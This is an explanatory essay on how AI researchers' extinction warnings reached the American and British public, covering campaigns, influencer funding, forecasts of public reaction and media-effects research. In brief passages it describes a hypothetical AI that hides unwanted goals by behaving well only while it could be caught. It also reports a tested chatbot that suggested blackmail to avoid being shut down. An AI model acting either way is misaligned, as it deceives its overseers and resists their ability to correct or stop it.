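# How the public in the United States and Britain reacts when experts' fears about AI become news

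## How expert worry about AI reached the public, 2014 to August 2026

Since the early 2000s a small number of researchers have argued that artificial intelligence could one day escape human control and kill everyone. For most of that time they argued mainly with one another. Newspapers and magazines gave the subject some coverage in 2014 and 2015, after a book about it became a best-seller. Coverage grew much wider in 2023, and the subject became headline news in September 2026, when staff of AI companies resigned or published essays about the danger. By then Americans and Britons had had twelve years to hear the warnings, but few of the people giving them had tried to reach the public before 2023.

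### The basic ideas

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's future. It is broader than extinction risk because it includes futures in which people survive but never regain control of what happens to them. A much-quoted description is an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently or drastically curtail its potential". Even critics use it, as in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a news release about a group of ethicists who think that talk of distant disasters draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

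Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than the best humans at almost every task. No company has built it yet.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can simply read from those numbers what goals, if any, the system has acquired. Testing may not reveal them either. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, worried that a capable system with unwanted aims would behave well for as long as misbehaving would get it caught. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes several versions of this problem. The argument, then, is that if a company builds superintelligence before anyone has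 solved alignment, the system will pursue aims that nobody chose, and people will be unable to stop it.

Most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. They think the forecasters overestimate existing systems and underestimate how complicated the real world is.

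### Why specialists kept the discussion to themselves

The debate developed on internet forums such as LessWrong, in very long posts with their own vocabulary. The researcher Katja Grace wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace (2022)) that, as far as she knew, the field's early thinkers had won people over without ever writing a persuasive account that took less than two hours to read. In 2026 Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, told a room of video makers that ordinary people do not talk about "mesa-optimizers" (roughly, trained systems that pursue goals of their own) and will not understand anyone who does.

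The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, had aimed its outreach at people who might do relevant technical work, according to its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the assumption behind this approach, that a few very clever people with enough money and computing power could save the world without anyone else's help or permission. Donors mostly shared that assumption. Over a decade they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on getting elite institutions to take the risk seriously, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and placed people in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

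Many in the field also doubted that the public could follow the argument, but Grace disagreed. She had explained the risk to Uber drivers and to her therapist without much trouble, and she guessed that the sceptics hardest to persuade were in intellectual circles close to the field. Her evidence comes from friendly conversations, however, and a driver who seems to agree has not necessarily changed his mind.

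The fear of starting a race rested on a more careful argument. Karnofsky reasoned that to worry someone about AI, you have to convince them both that AI could soon become enormously powerful and that building it carelessly is dangerous. The second claim means little without the first, but the first is much easier to grasp. A listener may take in only the first and conclude that his own country or company should build powerful AI before its rivals do. Karnofsky worried most about national security officials. He wrote that he had seen this happen in several important cases but felt he should not give examples, so readers have to take his word for it. *AGI and mainstream culture*, a LessWrong post from 2017, took this reasoning to its conclusion and argued that it was safer to keep the subject out of the mainstream while the public still associated dangerous AI with the *Terminator* films and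 found it laughable.

There is at least one public case of a warning about AI encouraging people to build it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of superintelligence was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Transformer takes this as a sign that the fear of warnings having this effect was not paranoid. But the case is weak support for keeping quiet in public, because the readers who responded by building the technology were technologists, the sort of people the field was courting, so speaking only to elites had not prevented a race.

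Some people also expected the public to ridicule their warnings about AI, while others expected the public to believe them and panic. Akash (2023), in *The Overton Window widens*, described colleagues who were nervous about saying in public that AI might overpower humanity, because it sounded too strange. (The Overton window is the range of opinions one can voice without seeming extreme.) *Alignment is hard communicating that is harder*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out by quantitative reasoning how to do the most good), described an imagined scenario in which the stock market collapsed and people broke the law because they thought nothing mattered any more.

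By the spring of 2023, people were openly arguing against silence. *The social alignment problem*, another LessWrong post, answered the common objections to speaking out. It countered the claim that the public would not listen by saying that non-technical friends tended to agree at once. It answered the worry about crying wolf by saying that a campaign takes months to prepare, even if the right time to launch it is still to come. It also argued that politeness towards the AI companies had achieved nothing, and that governments would notice the power of AI anyway, so they might as well hear about the danger at the same time. The author admitted that all of this could be wrong, since nobody had discussed strategy at length. That admission suggests that the reticence was more a habit than a tested policy.

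### 2014 to 2022: a best-seller and famous names

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* with a university press in July 2014. It became a New York Times best-seller. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called the book a "dense meditation" and found its place on the list curious, and Bostrom's website still calls it a surprise. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave warnings of his own. Newspapers ran opinion pieces trying to debunk these men, often after misstating what they had said. Two more books for general readers followed, by the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017 and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2019.

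None of this seems to have changed public opinion very deeply. In March 2023 a campaigner commenting on Akash's post said that Hawking, Bostrom and Musk had spoken out for nearly a decade without changing the common understanding. He was impatient for progress, so his comment can't be taken as a measure of public opinion, but nobody in the discussion of outreach claimed that the public had already been persuaded.

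### 2023: ten weeks of warnings

Things changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, millions of people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation. The best-known warnings then came within about ten weeks of each other.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible.

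A week later Yudkowsky argued in TIME magazine that a pause was not enough. He wrote that he expected every human being to die if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. He asked for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the huge computing jobs that produce new models, enforced by an international agreement. The article was TIME's most visited page for a week, according to MIRI, which had not expected such a good reception. One reader was John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore who by his own account knew nothing about AI. He went on to run a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to people like himself.

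On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton, like Bengio, had helped invent the methods behind the new systems, and he had no history as a campaigner. MIRI judged the two scientists' public statements pivotal in getting other researchers to take the risk of extinction seriously. It is not known how many members of the public heard them.

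On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the technology.

Accounts of the news coverage differ. CNN's media newsletter complained that news organisations had treated the statement as just another headline, and that some major ones had not put an article about it on their home pages. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes a flood of doomsday stories, including a June TIME cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Both may be right, since CNN was describing how prominently editors placed one story on one day, and Freethink the tone of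 several months of coverage. Neither counted articles or readers. Some observers distrusted the alarm as a whole. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said "Ghost stories are contagious", according to OODA Loop, a technology digest.

Experts' fears had reached politicians, at least. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum on AI that year by asking the guests, who included MIRI's chief executive, for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe.

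The reception changed MIRI's plans. MIRI had lost hope that technical research would succeed in time but now had some hope that people would listen, so it put policy and communications ahead of research. In a separate communications strategy in 2024, it said its aim was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. At least one colleague disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She expected more from evidence that could persuade government scientists and decision-makers at the AI companies than from philosophical arguments addressed to the public.

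### 2025: a blunter book and a call for prohibition

As part of this turn, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025 with Little, Brown, a general publisher. It was about a hundred pages shorter than Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and its title gave its conclusion. It reached the New York Times best-seller list on 5 October, and Soares toured with it into 2026.

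That same October the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, but the new statement called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. This gave the public a say in the outcome, whereas the appeals of 2023 were addressed to laboratories and governments. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and people with no connection to the field, such as Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

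### 2026: video creators and influencers

Books and open letters reach people who read books and open letters. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British nonprofit ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public", and that much of the public now gets its information from online creators. ControlAI's own message is plain enough: experts rank the danger with nuclear war, and governments can prevent it by prohibiting superintelligence, as ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* puts it on the organisation's home page. What it lacked was an audience, and it found that it could pay for one. The newspaper gave these figures for videos on YouTube:

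| Video | Who made or sponsored it | Views by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | ControlAI | just over 8,000 |
| A single paid collaboration, 2025 | ControlAI and a creator | 1.6 million |
| An episode of the science show *SciShow* | Hank Green's channel, with ControlAI as sponsor | 1.8 million |
| The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary | the film's makers | 5.8 million |
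| A video about an experiment at Anthropic | Drew Spartz's channel, *Species* | 10 million |

One paid collaboration drew about 200 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's own channel. The Future of Life Institute had also backed 30 projects since starting a digital media fund in 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley took on about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their work in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. Politicians also helped. Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, and appeared with Ladish in a video that spread widely.

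View counts are a poor measure of how many people took in a warning of extinction, because some of the sponsored videos never mention it and instead cover how fast AI is improving or odd behaviour in existing systems. Green, whose channel was paid by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. The platforms also shape the message. Spartz's most successful video, about a chatbot that suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, did poorly at first. It became popular after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper.

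The AI industry's allies were buying the same kind of attention. Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to a political fund backed by technology investors, reportedly paid influencers to praise American AI in videos of their family routines, and later to warn about China. Marketing agencies offered some creators thousands of dollars a video, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relied on reporting by WIRED.

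Not everyone who feared superintelligence welcomed the effort to involve the public. The commentator Anton Leicht considered expert credibility one of the field's best assets and thought a badly run popular movement could ruin it. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replied in the same Transformer article that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that the groups that took part would shape the law.

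One of these projects, a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, opened in July 2026 with partial funding from MIRI. Nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, moved into a Berkeley conference centre. They lived rent-free but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. The videos did not have to mention AI, and the organisers worked hard to convince residents of this, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*. The organisers would welcome more videos about the danger, but they mainly hoped that some residents would become famous and have followers who trusted them. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," said one organiser, who works for MIRI.

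## What people expected the public to do

The organisers of the Berkeley bootcamp wanted to be able to call on popular creators because they expected to need the public eventually. Some people who worried about AI expected the public to be furious at the companies, while others expected indifference. Still others thought the warnings would do harm, either because politicians would mishandle them or because the danger was mostly imaginary. Few of these forecasters had data on public opinion. They argued from psychology, earlier political causes and conversations, and most wrote before company staff made headlines in September 2026.

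### Moral backlash

In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people could come to see AI research as evil, and that the stigma could slow it more than regulation or a formal moratorium would. He entered the essay in a May 2023 contest that asked how likely it was that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, by January 2043. Miller argued that the field might not keep attracting money and talent, whereas many forecasters assumed it would and treated the question as one of technical difficulty.

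Decades of films such as *The Terminator* have taught most adults to fear artificial minds, so Miller thought a scandal would only have to direct that fear at a real product. He expected job losses to do this within 5 to 20 years. Office workers might lose their jobs before manual workers, since language models were improving faster than robots. Unemployed lawyers and software engineers would then have the skills, savings and free time to organise. He also expected outrage at sexual uses of AI, such as chatbots that imitate a neighbour or a former lover, and at criminals who used hacked cars or drones to kill.

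The stigma would then spread to anyone who dealt with the industry. Researchers used to prestige would become about as respectable as arms dealers, and would leave for cybersecurity or computer games. Investors would avoid AI as many already avoid tobacco, and banks, landlords and cloud providers would turn AI companies away. The disgust would make laws easier to pass, as it did with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s.

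Miller's list of triggers has no separate heading for extinction. A commenter on the essay thought the real provocation would be learning the goals of insiders (people who work, or recently worked, at the companies that build the most advanced AI). OpenAI openly aims to build systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and some researchers look forward to machines that replace humanity. Miller agreed, and predicted that most people would regard this as treason to the species.

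The LessWrong post that argued against silence in the spring of 2023 similarly described a public that already believed AI could be dangerous but had not taken the idea in, like casual Christians who keep sinning although they officially believe in hell. Its author expected that if AI safety became as fashionable a cause as climate change, AI companies would find it harder to hire and raise money.

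Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought the public's reaction depended largely on how the speaker behaved. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that listeners pick up on shame. If someone who privately expects AI to kill everyone mumbles that it might help terrorists, listeners learn that the larger fear is embarrassing. He cited advance praise for the book he had written with Yudkowsky as fairly solid evidence that people were ready to listen. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. However, people who agree to read an unpublished book about extinction are not a representative sample of the public. Soares wrote that if the book's campaign went well, there was a real chance that politicians,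 journalists and "your neighbor" would take the danger seriously by the end of 2025.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped to draft it, thought a slightly milder version might have survived. Soares thought the bill failed because it was too mild. He reasoned that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, so politicians took the bill for an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors. He admitted that the episode fitted both explanations.

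Some who expected a backlash doubted that it would help. One reader of *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* on LessWrong confidently predicted that outrage would not slow AI enough to matter, because it would be set off by misuse of today's limited systems and most of the danger lies elsewhere. *Our current big stupid*, another post from the same circle, raised the possibility that 40% of people would come to see that AI could take over, for instance if another 1% of the population lost their jobs every month. It complained that almost nobody had worked out what to do with so much support.

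Public attitudes might also change suddenly. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who has studied cognitive biases, pointed to the start of COVID, when a few frightened people alarmed their friends and average attitudes changed within weeks. In *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* (2024), he argued that people who are unconcerned about AI are picturing a chatbot that waits for questions. They might react very differently to a system that has its own goals and keeps working when nobody is watching. If Herd is right, even a good poll about today's AI is weak evidence of what people will think later.

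### Indifference

By late 2025, the extinction warnings had been in the news for more than two years without producing a mass movement. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but they think most people cannot engage with warnings about it. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI.

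Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about an AI takeover might fail to engage the public. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of death cling to their existing beliefs and play down or avoid the reminder. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would therefore attract attention but then put people off. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage best with information that relates to their own lives (the self-reference effect), and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that those already in the field are unusually able to hear about their own deaths and stay effective, which would make them poor judges of what works on everyone else.

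Nuclear war is hard to explain with this theory, because it too threatens everyone, yet *The Day After*, a 1983 film about it, did affect public opinion. According to the paper, the subject was not remote from viewers' experience, because they knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many millions of people remembered the Second World War. This explanation relies entirely on self-reference. If reminders of death reliably made people turn away, the film should also have failed to affect opinion.

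The paper predicts that stories about jobs and children will affect the public far more. A parent can easily imagine a teenager who confides in a chatbot and then takes his own life, and people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. The paper also suggests, based partly on Seismic's own market research, that many people see AI as one more part of a system that makes their lives less secure. It therefore argues that campaigners should start from those grievances. This would raise the salience of AI (how much it matters to people when nobody prompts them), which would give politicians a reason to pass laws that also reduce the larger risks.

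Miller and Seismic agree that lost jobs will anger people. They disagree about whether a warning of extinction adds to that anger or only loses the audience. The title of a 2026 LessWrong post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, is compatible with both views, since a speaker who opens with something else can still bring up extinction later.

John Sherman, the Baltimore video producer converted by Yudkowsky's TIME article, wanted the movement to take up many of the public's worries about AI at once. Extinction remained his main concern, he told Transformer in 2026, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He imagined a family in Ohio with several such worries. The father dislikes the new AI rules at his office, a data centre is being built behind the local school, nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and the older daughter wants to leave college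 and work in construction.

Alex McCoy of Humans First called such worries symptoms. He said the underlying problem was a set of investors and executives who answer to nobody, and that fear of losing control to AI was another way of seeing the same problem. He did not think that talk of extinction among rich technologists would bring hundreds of people to a protest. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people had marched on Anthropic's San Francisco office that March with placards about pausing AI.

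People with different concerns about AI may not unite. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little to connect Hollywood writers on strike over AI clauses, towns protesting against a data centre and researchers reporting on the singularity (the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control).

### Backfire

In 2023, Herd hoped for more AI scares after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved so aggressively that some sceptics changed their minds. But in *AI scares and changing public beliefs* (Herd, 2023), he also warned that opinion could polarise along party or ideological lines. He gave the example of climate change, where he wrote that half the public grew more sceptical while the evidence and expert opinion converged.

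Herd attributed this to social rewards. People benefit socially from sharing the important beliefs of those around them, so they easily think of arguments for those beliefs and avoid thinking about arguments against them. A speaker who sounds too certain makes this worse. Someone who hears that humanity is doomed with 99% probability will decide that the speaker is crazy before hearing the assumptions behind the number. Herd thought there was still time in 2023, because most people's views on AI were weak and did not yet follow party lines. He recommended humility and empathy.

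A commenter on Herd's 2024 essay predicted that Republicans would favour faster AI development, Democrats would favour safety, and between 10% and 50% of the public would want to ban AI whatever the consequences. Herd found this plausible. He added that he would refuse an alliance with people worried about everyday harms if it made polarisation worse. Sherman and McCoy want roughly that alliance. Herd's manner has since changed. In *So where's this AI thing going*, written after the staff warnings of September 2026, he says that being vague makes you sound like a liar, and he wants to widen the range of acceptable opinion further.

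Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies global catastrophes, worried in 2023 that the campaign to warn people about AI might have succeeded too soon. Scientists and company heads had recently endorsed its warnings, but he thought it most likely that AI capable of killing everyone was more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 people would have seen useful products and some ordinary harm, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the exhaustion of the world's resources, now does to many people. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed just as the real danger was approaching. He advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knows when the danger will arrive. Some readers replied that AI would keep doing astonishing things, so nobody would think the warnings foolish. Another answered that people would think astonishing products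 were harmless if they enjoyed using them, and would blame the pessimists for delaying them.

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht objected to the kind of politics a mass movement would create. He argued that useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology, while members of a movement tend to see a change of goal as betrayal. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would already be out of date. Members also could not tell whether they were succeeding, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling in the way that road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expected such a movement to drift towards causes with wider appeal, such as hostility to big companies or worry about the environment. He compared it with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people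 behind one demand and could not easily unite them behind another. A reader disputed the comparison because much the same coalition had come together again within a decade to complain that elites had thwarted Brexit. The reader thought shifting goals might suit a populist movement very well, even if they produced bad policy.

Leicht also feared that donor-organised campaigns would weaken the support that already existed. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill, and he thought they did so because the opposition looked genuine. If donors had organised it, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf, meaning a paid campaign presented as a popular one. He also expected researchers funded by the same donors to take the blame for anything foolish that protesters did.

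Leicht restated the case in *Seductive Salience* (2026), arguing that once an AI issue becomes prominent, its fate depends more on the public mood than on the merits of any policy. He expected voters to blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause. He thought public anger was effective at blocking policies, as it had been with the ban on state laws, but led to badly designed ones. His example of bad design was a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two left-wing members of Congress whom campaigners had helped to interest in AI safety. He called the bill an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea. *Artificial Debates*, a Substack essay, has a harsher forecast, in which an opportunistic political force notices the feeling against AI and builds a professional, radical movement around it.

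### Whether to address the public at all

The broadest argument for not telling the public about the dangers of AI appeared in a 2022 forum post, before ChatGPT was released. *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder* imagined a market crash and widespread lawbreaking, and said effective altruists roughly agreed that being blunt with the public would cause "social havoc". It added that people who misunderstood the danger might form movements against job-stealing robots or prepare to fight machines in the streets. The author cited no survey or historical case in support.

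One reader called the claim about havoc odd and patronising, arguing that most people have a reasonable grasp of climate change, which was not obvious at first either, and have not caused havoc over it. Another replied that climate change was exactly the worry, because half the politicians in the United States now feel obliged to oppose whatever the other side proposes. This reply shifted the concern from havoc to party politics. Someone else questioned whether havoc would be so bad if it led to regulations that stifled AI progress.

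In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. An article in Transformer suggested that such an attack was foreseeable when a small community warned of the danger before building a coalition through which frightened people could act. It also pointed out that decades of climate activism had produced less violence than one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people.

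Sherman thought secrecy was wrong whatever its effects. In a comment under Leicht's 2025 essay, he wrote that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who may know about the greatest risk to their families. Leicht replied that he didn't mind people taking an interest and objected only to donors and strategists manufacturing a movement. But in *Seductive Salience* he wants to keep public attention off some subjects, including international treaties, for as long as possible, and he admits that the democratic objection to this troubles him deeply. He answers that elected representatives may try to find a solution first, and that voters can then judge their record.

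### Needless panic

Critics who call fears about AI a "technopanic", a moral panic over a new technology, think the public is being frightened for no good reason. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen called the fears irrational and described building AI as fast as possible as a moral obligation. He has since dismissed the warnings as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

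Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on how the press turned against the big technology companies, gave a fuller account in Freethink in 2025, starting with what editors gain from fear. A Guardian journalist reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. In an analysis of British coverage from early 2023, only 13% of headlines were about positive uses of AI. Alarming stories are also cheaper to produce than careful ones.

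Weiss-Blatt traces the alarm to effective altruism and to the rationalist movement that grew up around LessWrong. She says that three rich donors made possible hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. One of the three, Sam Bankman-Fried, is now in prison for fraud. She argues that reporters who quote a warning should tell readers who its source is and who funds that source's work.

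She thinks the fear does damage even if AI never does, because people who believe humanity's survival is at stake will consider almost any remedy. She lists proposals to monitor computers, shut down freely available models and give governments exclusive control of AI laboratories. Some people have talked of air strikes on data centres.

Weiss-Blatt spends little time on whether the warnings are true. She says the scenarios have many flaws and moves on to the people behind them. Some of the journalists she interviewed, however, attributed at least some of the alarm to the technology itself. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker told her that AI, unlike social media, might act on its own, and Karen Hao, then at The Wall Street Journal, said the long-term worries grew out of real short-term ones.

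| Forecast | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral backlash | People condemn the AI companies, which then lose staff, money and suppliers | People hear the warnings and believe them, but the companies hire and raise money as easily as before |
| Indifference | Extinction warnings fail to hold attention, while threats to jobs and children move people to act | Extinction warnings on their own move people to act as much as warnings about jobs or children |
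| Backfire | Opinion splits by party, those who warned early lose credibility, or public pressure produces bad laws | After years of heavy coverage the parties are about equally worried, people still trust those who warned them, and the laws resemble what specialists asked for |
| Needless panic | Fear rises and falls with alarming coverage, and leads to harmful policies or violence | Worry hardly changes when the tone of coverage does, or it comes mainly from people's own experience of AI |

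## How expert opinion moves public opinion

All of these forecasts depend on what happens to a warning after an expert gives it. Most people will never read an alignment paper or meet anyone who works at an AI company. They hear about the danger from journalists or friends, and then they may believe it, doubt it or forget it. Social scientists have studied these steps since the 1940s, mostly in election campaigns and in disputes over foreign policy and industrial hazards. Six of their theories are useful here, though researchers have rarely tested them on AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, only 3.2% analysed news media, and AGI was almost absent from the empirical work.

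### Which experts journalists quote

In 1990 Bennett's *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* proposed that leading American news organisations adjust the range of views in their stories and editorials to match the range that powerful officials voice. He called this indexing, as when wages are indexed to prices. In this account, reporters quote outsiders who agree with some official faction. They also cover people whom no official supports, but usually in stories about protests or law-breaking.

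Bennett tested the idea on New York Times coverage of Nicaragua from January 1983 to October 1986. For most of that time a majority in the House of Representatives resisted President Reagan's attempts to fund the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In mid-1986 the House gave in, after a campaign that accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism. Critics of the policy from outside government all but disappeared from the Times, even though polls showed that a strong majority of Americans opposed it. A newspaper that followed public opinion would have kept quoting those critics. Over the whole period, 604 of the 889 opinions in the paper's news stories came from US government sources and only 139 from other Americans.

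This is good evidence about one newspaper and one policy. But Bennett expected a narrower range of voices in foreign affairs than in areas such as civil liberties. Governments also know more than anyone else about their own secret wars, while companies and scientists know more about AI than officials do, so reporters have a reason to go to them directly. Sabry (2017) argued in *Unamerican Views* that the model does not apply outside the United States, so it may be a poor guide to the British press.

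If indexing holds for AI, the news media will cover experts' fears steadily only once powerful politicians disagree about them. Chuck Schumer's question about "p(doom)" in the Senate would then have led to more coverage than another open letter. If leaders of both parties agreed that America must build AI quickly, reporters would quote the worried experts less, whatever the polls showed.

### Which AI risks the press covers

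Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the AI risks that the press reported. They collected English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and had OpenAI's GPT-4o list every harm each article mentioned. This left them with 16,312 articles from 27 countries. An article could mention several kinds of harm.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
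|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination, breach of copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, instructions for making weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Loss of control over AI, human extinction | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9% |

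Economic harms alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risk. Right-biased and left-biased outlets, as classed by a media-rating website, differed only slightly in how often they mentioned existential risk, at 9.1% and 6.8% of their articles. Environmental harm appeared in 0.7% of articles from right-biased outlets and 2.4% from left-biased ones. Outlets near either political extreme mentioned almost every kind of risk more often than the least biased ones did. In Europe, 9.0% of articles mentioned existential risk, among the highest shares of any region.

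These numbers are rough, partly because Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about 26% of the articles they wanted. This was largely due to paywalls and dead links, so paywalled newspapers are probably under-represented. GPT-4o also often disagreed with the human coders about how to classify harms, and the researchers reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases. Their data end before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, and almost two years before the staff warnings of September 2026.

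### From coverage to priorities

The best-known research on whether such proportions matter to readers concerns agenda setting, the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested this during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes gave to the same issues.

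Voters' priorities matched the press's almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones (1 is a perfect match). In 18 of 24 comparisons, the priorities of voters who leaned towards one candidate were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about that candidate.

McCombs and Shaw wrote that these correlations did not prove that the press sets the agenda. Editors might have been following their readers, or both might have been reacting to the same events. They thought neither was likely, because voters saw almost nothing of the campaign except through the media, and none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. But they compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so they could not show that a person who read more about crime worried more about it. The correlations also rest on a handful of issues, so a close match could more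 easily occur by chance.

Later researchers repeated the work in other countries. They also extended it from issues to their attributes, the aspects of an issue that the news emphasises (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004). The original version predicts that when experts' fears about AI become headlines, more people will name AI as an important problem without prompting. This does not require people to believe the experts, because even a story that mocks the fears draws attention to AI. The attribute version predicts that people will worry most about the AI harms that the press covers most, such as lost jobs and deception.

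Agenda setting gives a simpler explanation of indifference to extinction than the one from Trippenbach and colleagues, who blamed the fear of death and the strangeness of the scenario. Perhaps people thought little about extinction because, until late 2024 at least, most news about AI risks was about something else. A long run of front-page stories about extinction should raise concern if agenda setting is at work, but make people turn away if Trippenbach and colleagues are right.

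### Friends and opinion leaders

Much of the influence on voters comes through other people rather than straight from the news. When the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied the 1940 presidential election, they expected to find that the press and radio changed votes, but voters told them that other people had mattered more. The researchers suggested a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, who follow the news closely, and from them to people who pay less attention. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz then studied everyday influence in Decatur, Illinois, and published the results in 1955. The leaders they found were mostly ordinary people whom friends and relatives consulted, and a person who influenced others on fashion might have no influence on politics.

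Katz concluded in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) that studies had largely confirmed the two-step hypothesis and considerably refined it. One refinement was that opinion leaders are also influenced mainly by other people, so influence may pass through many more than two steps.

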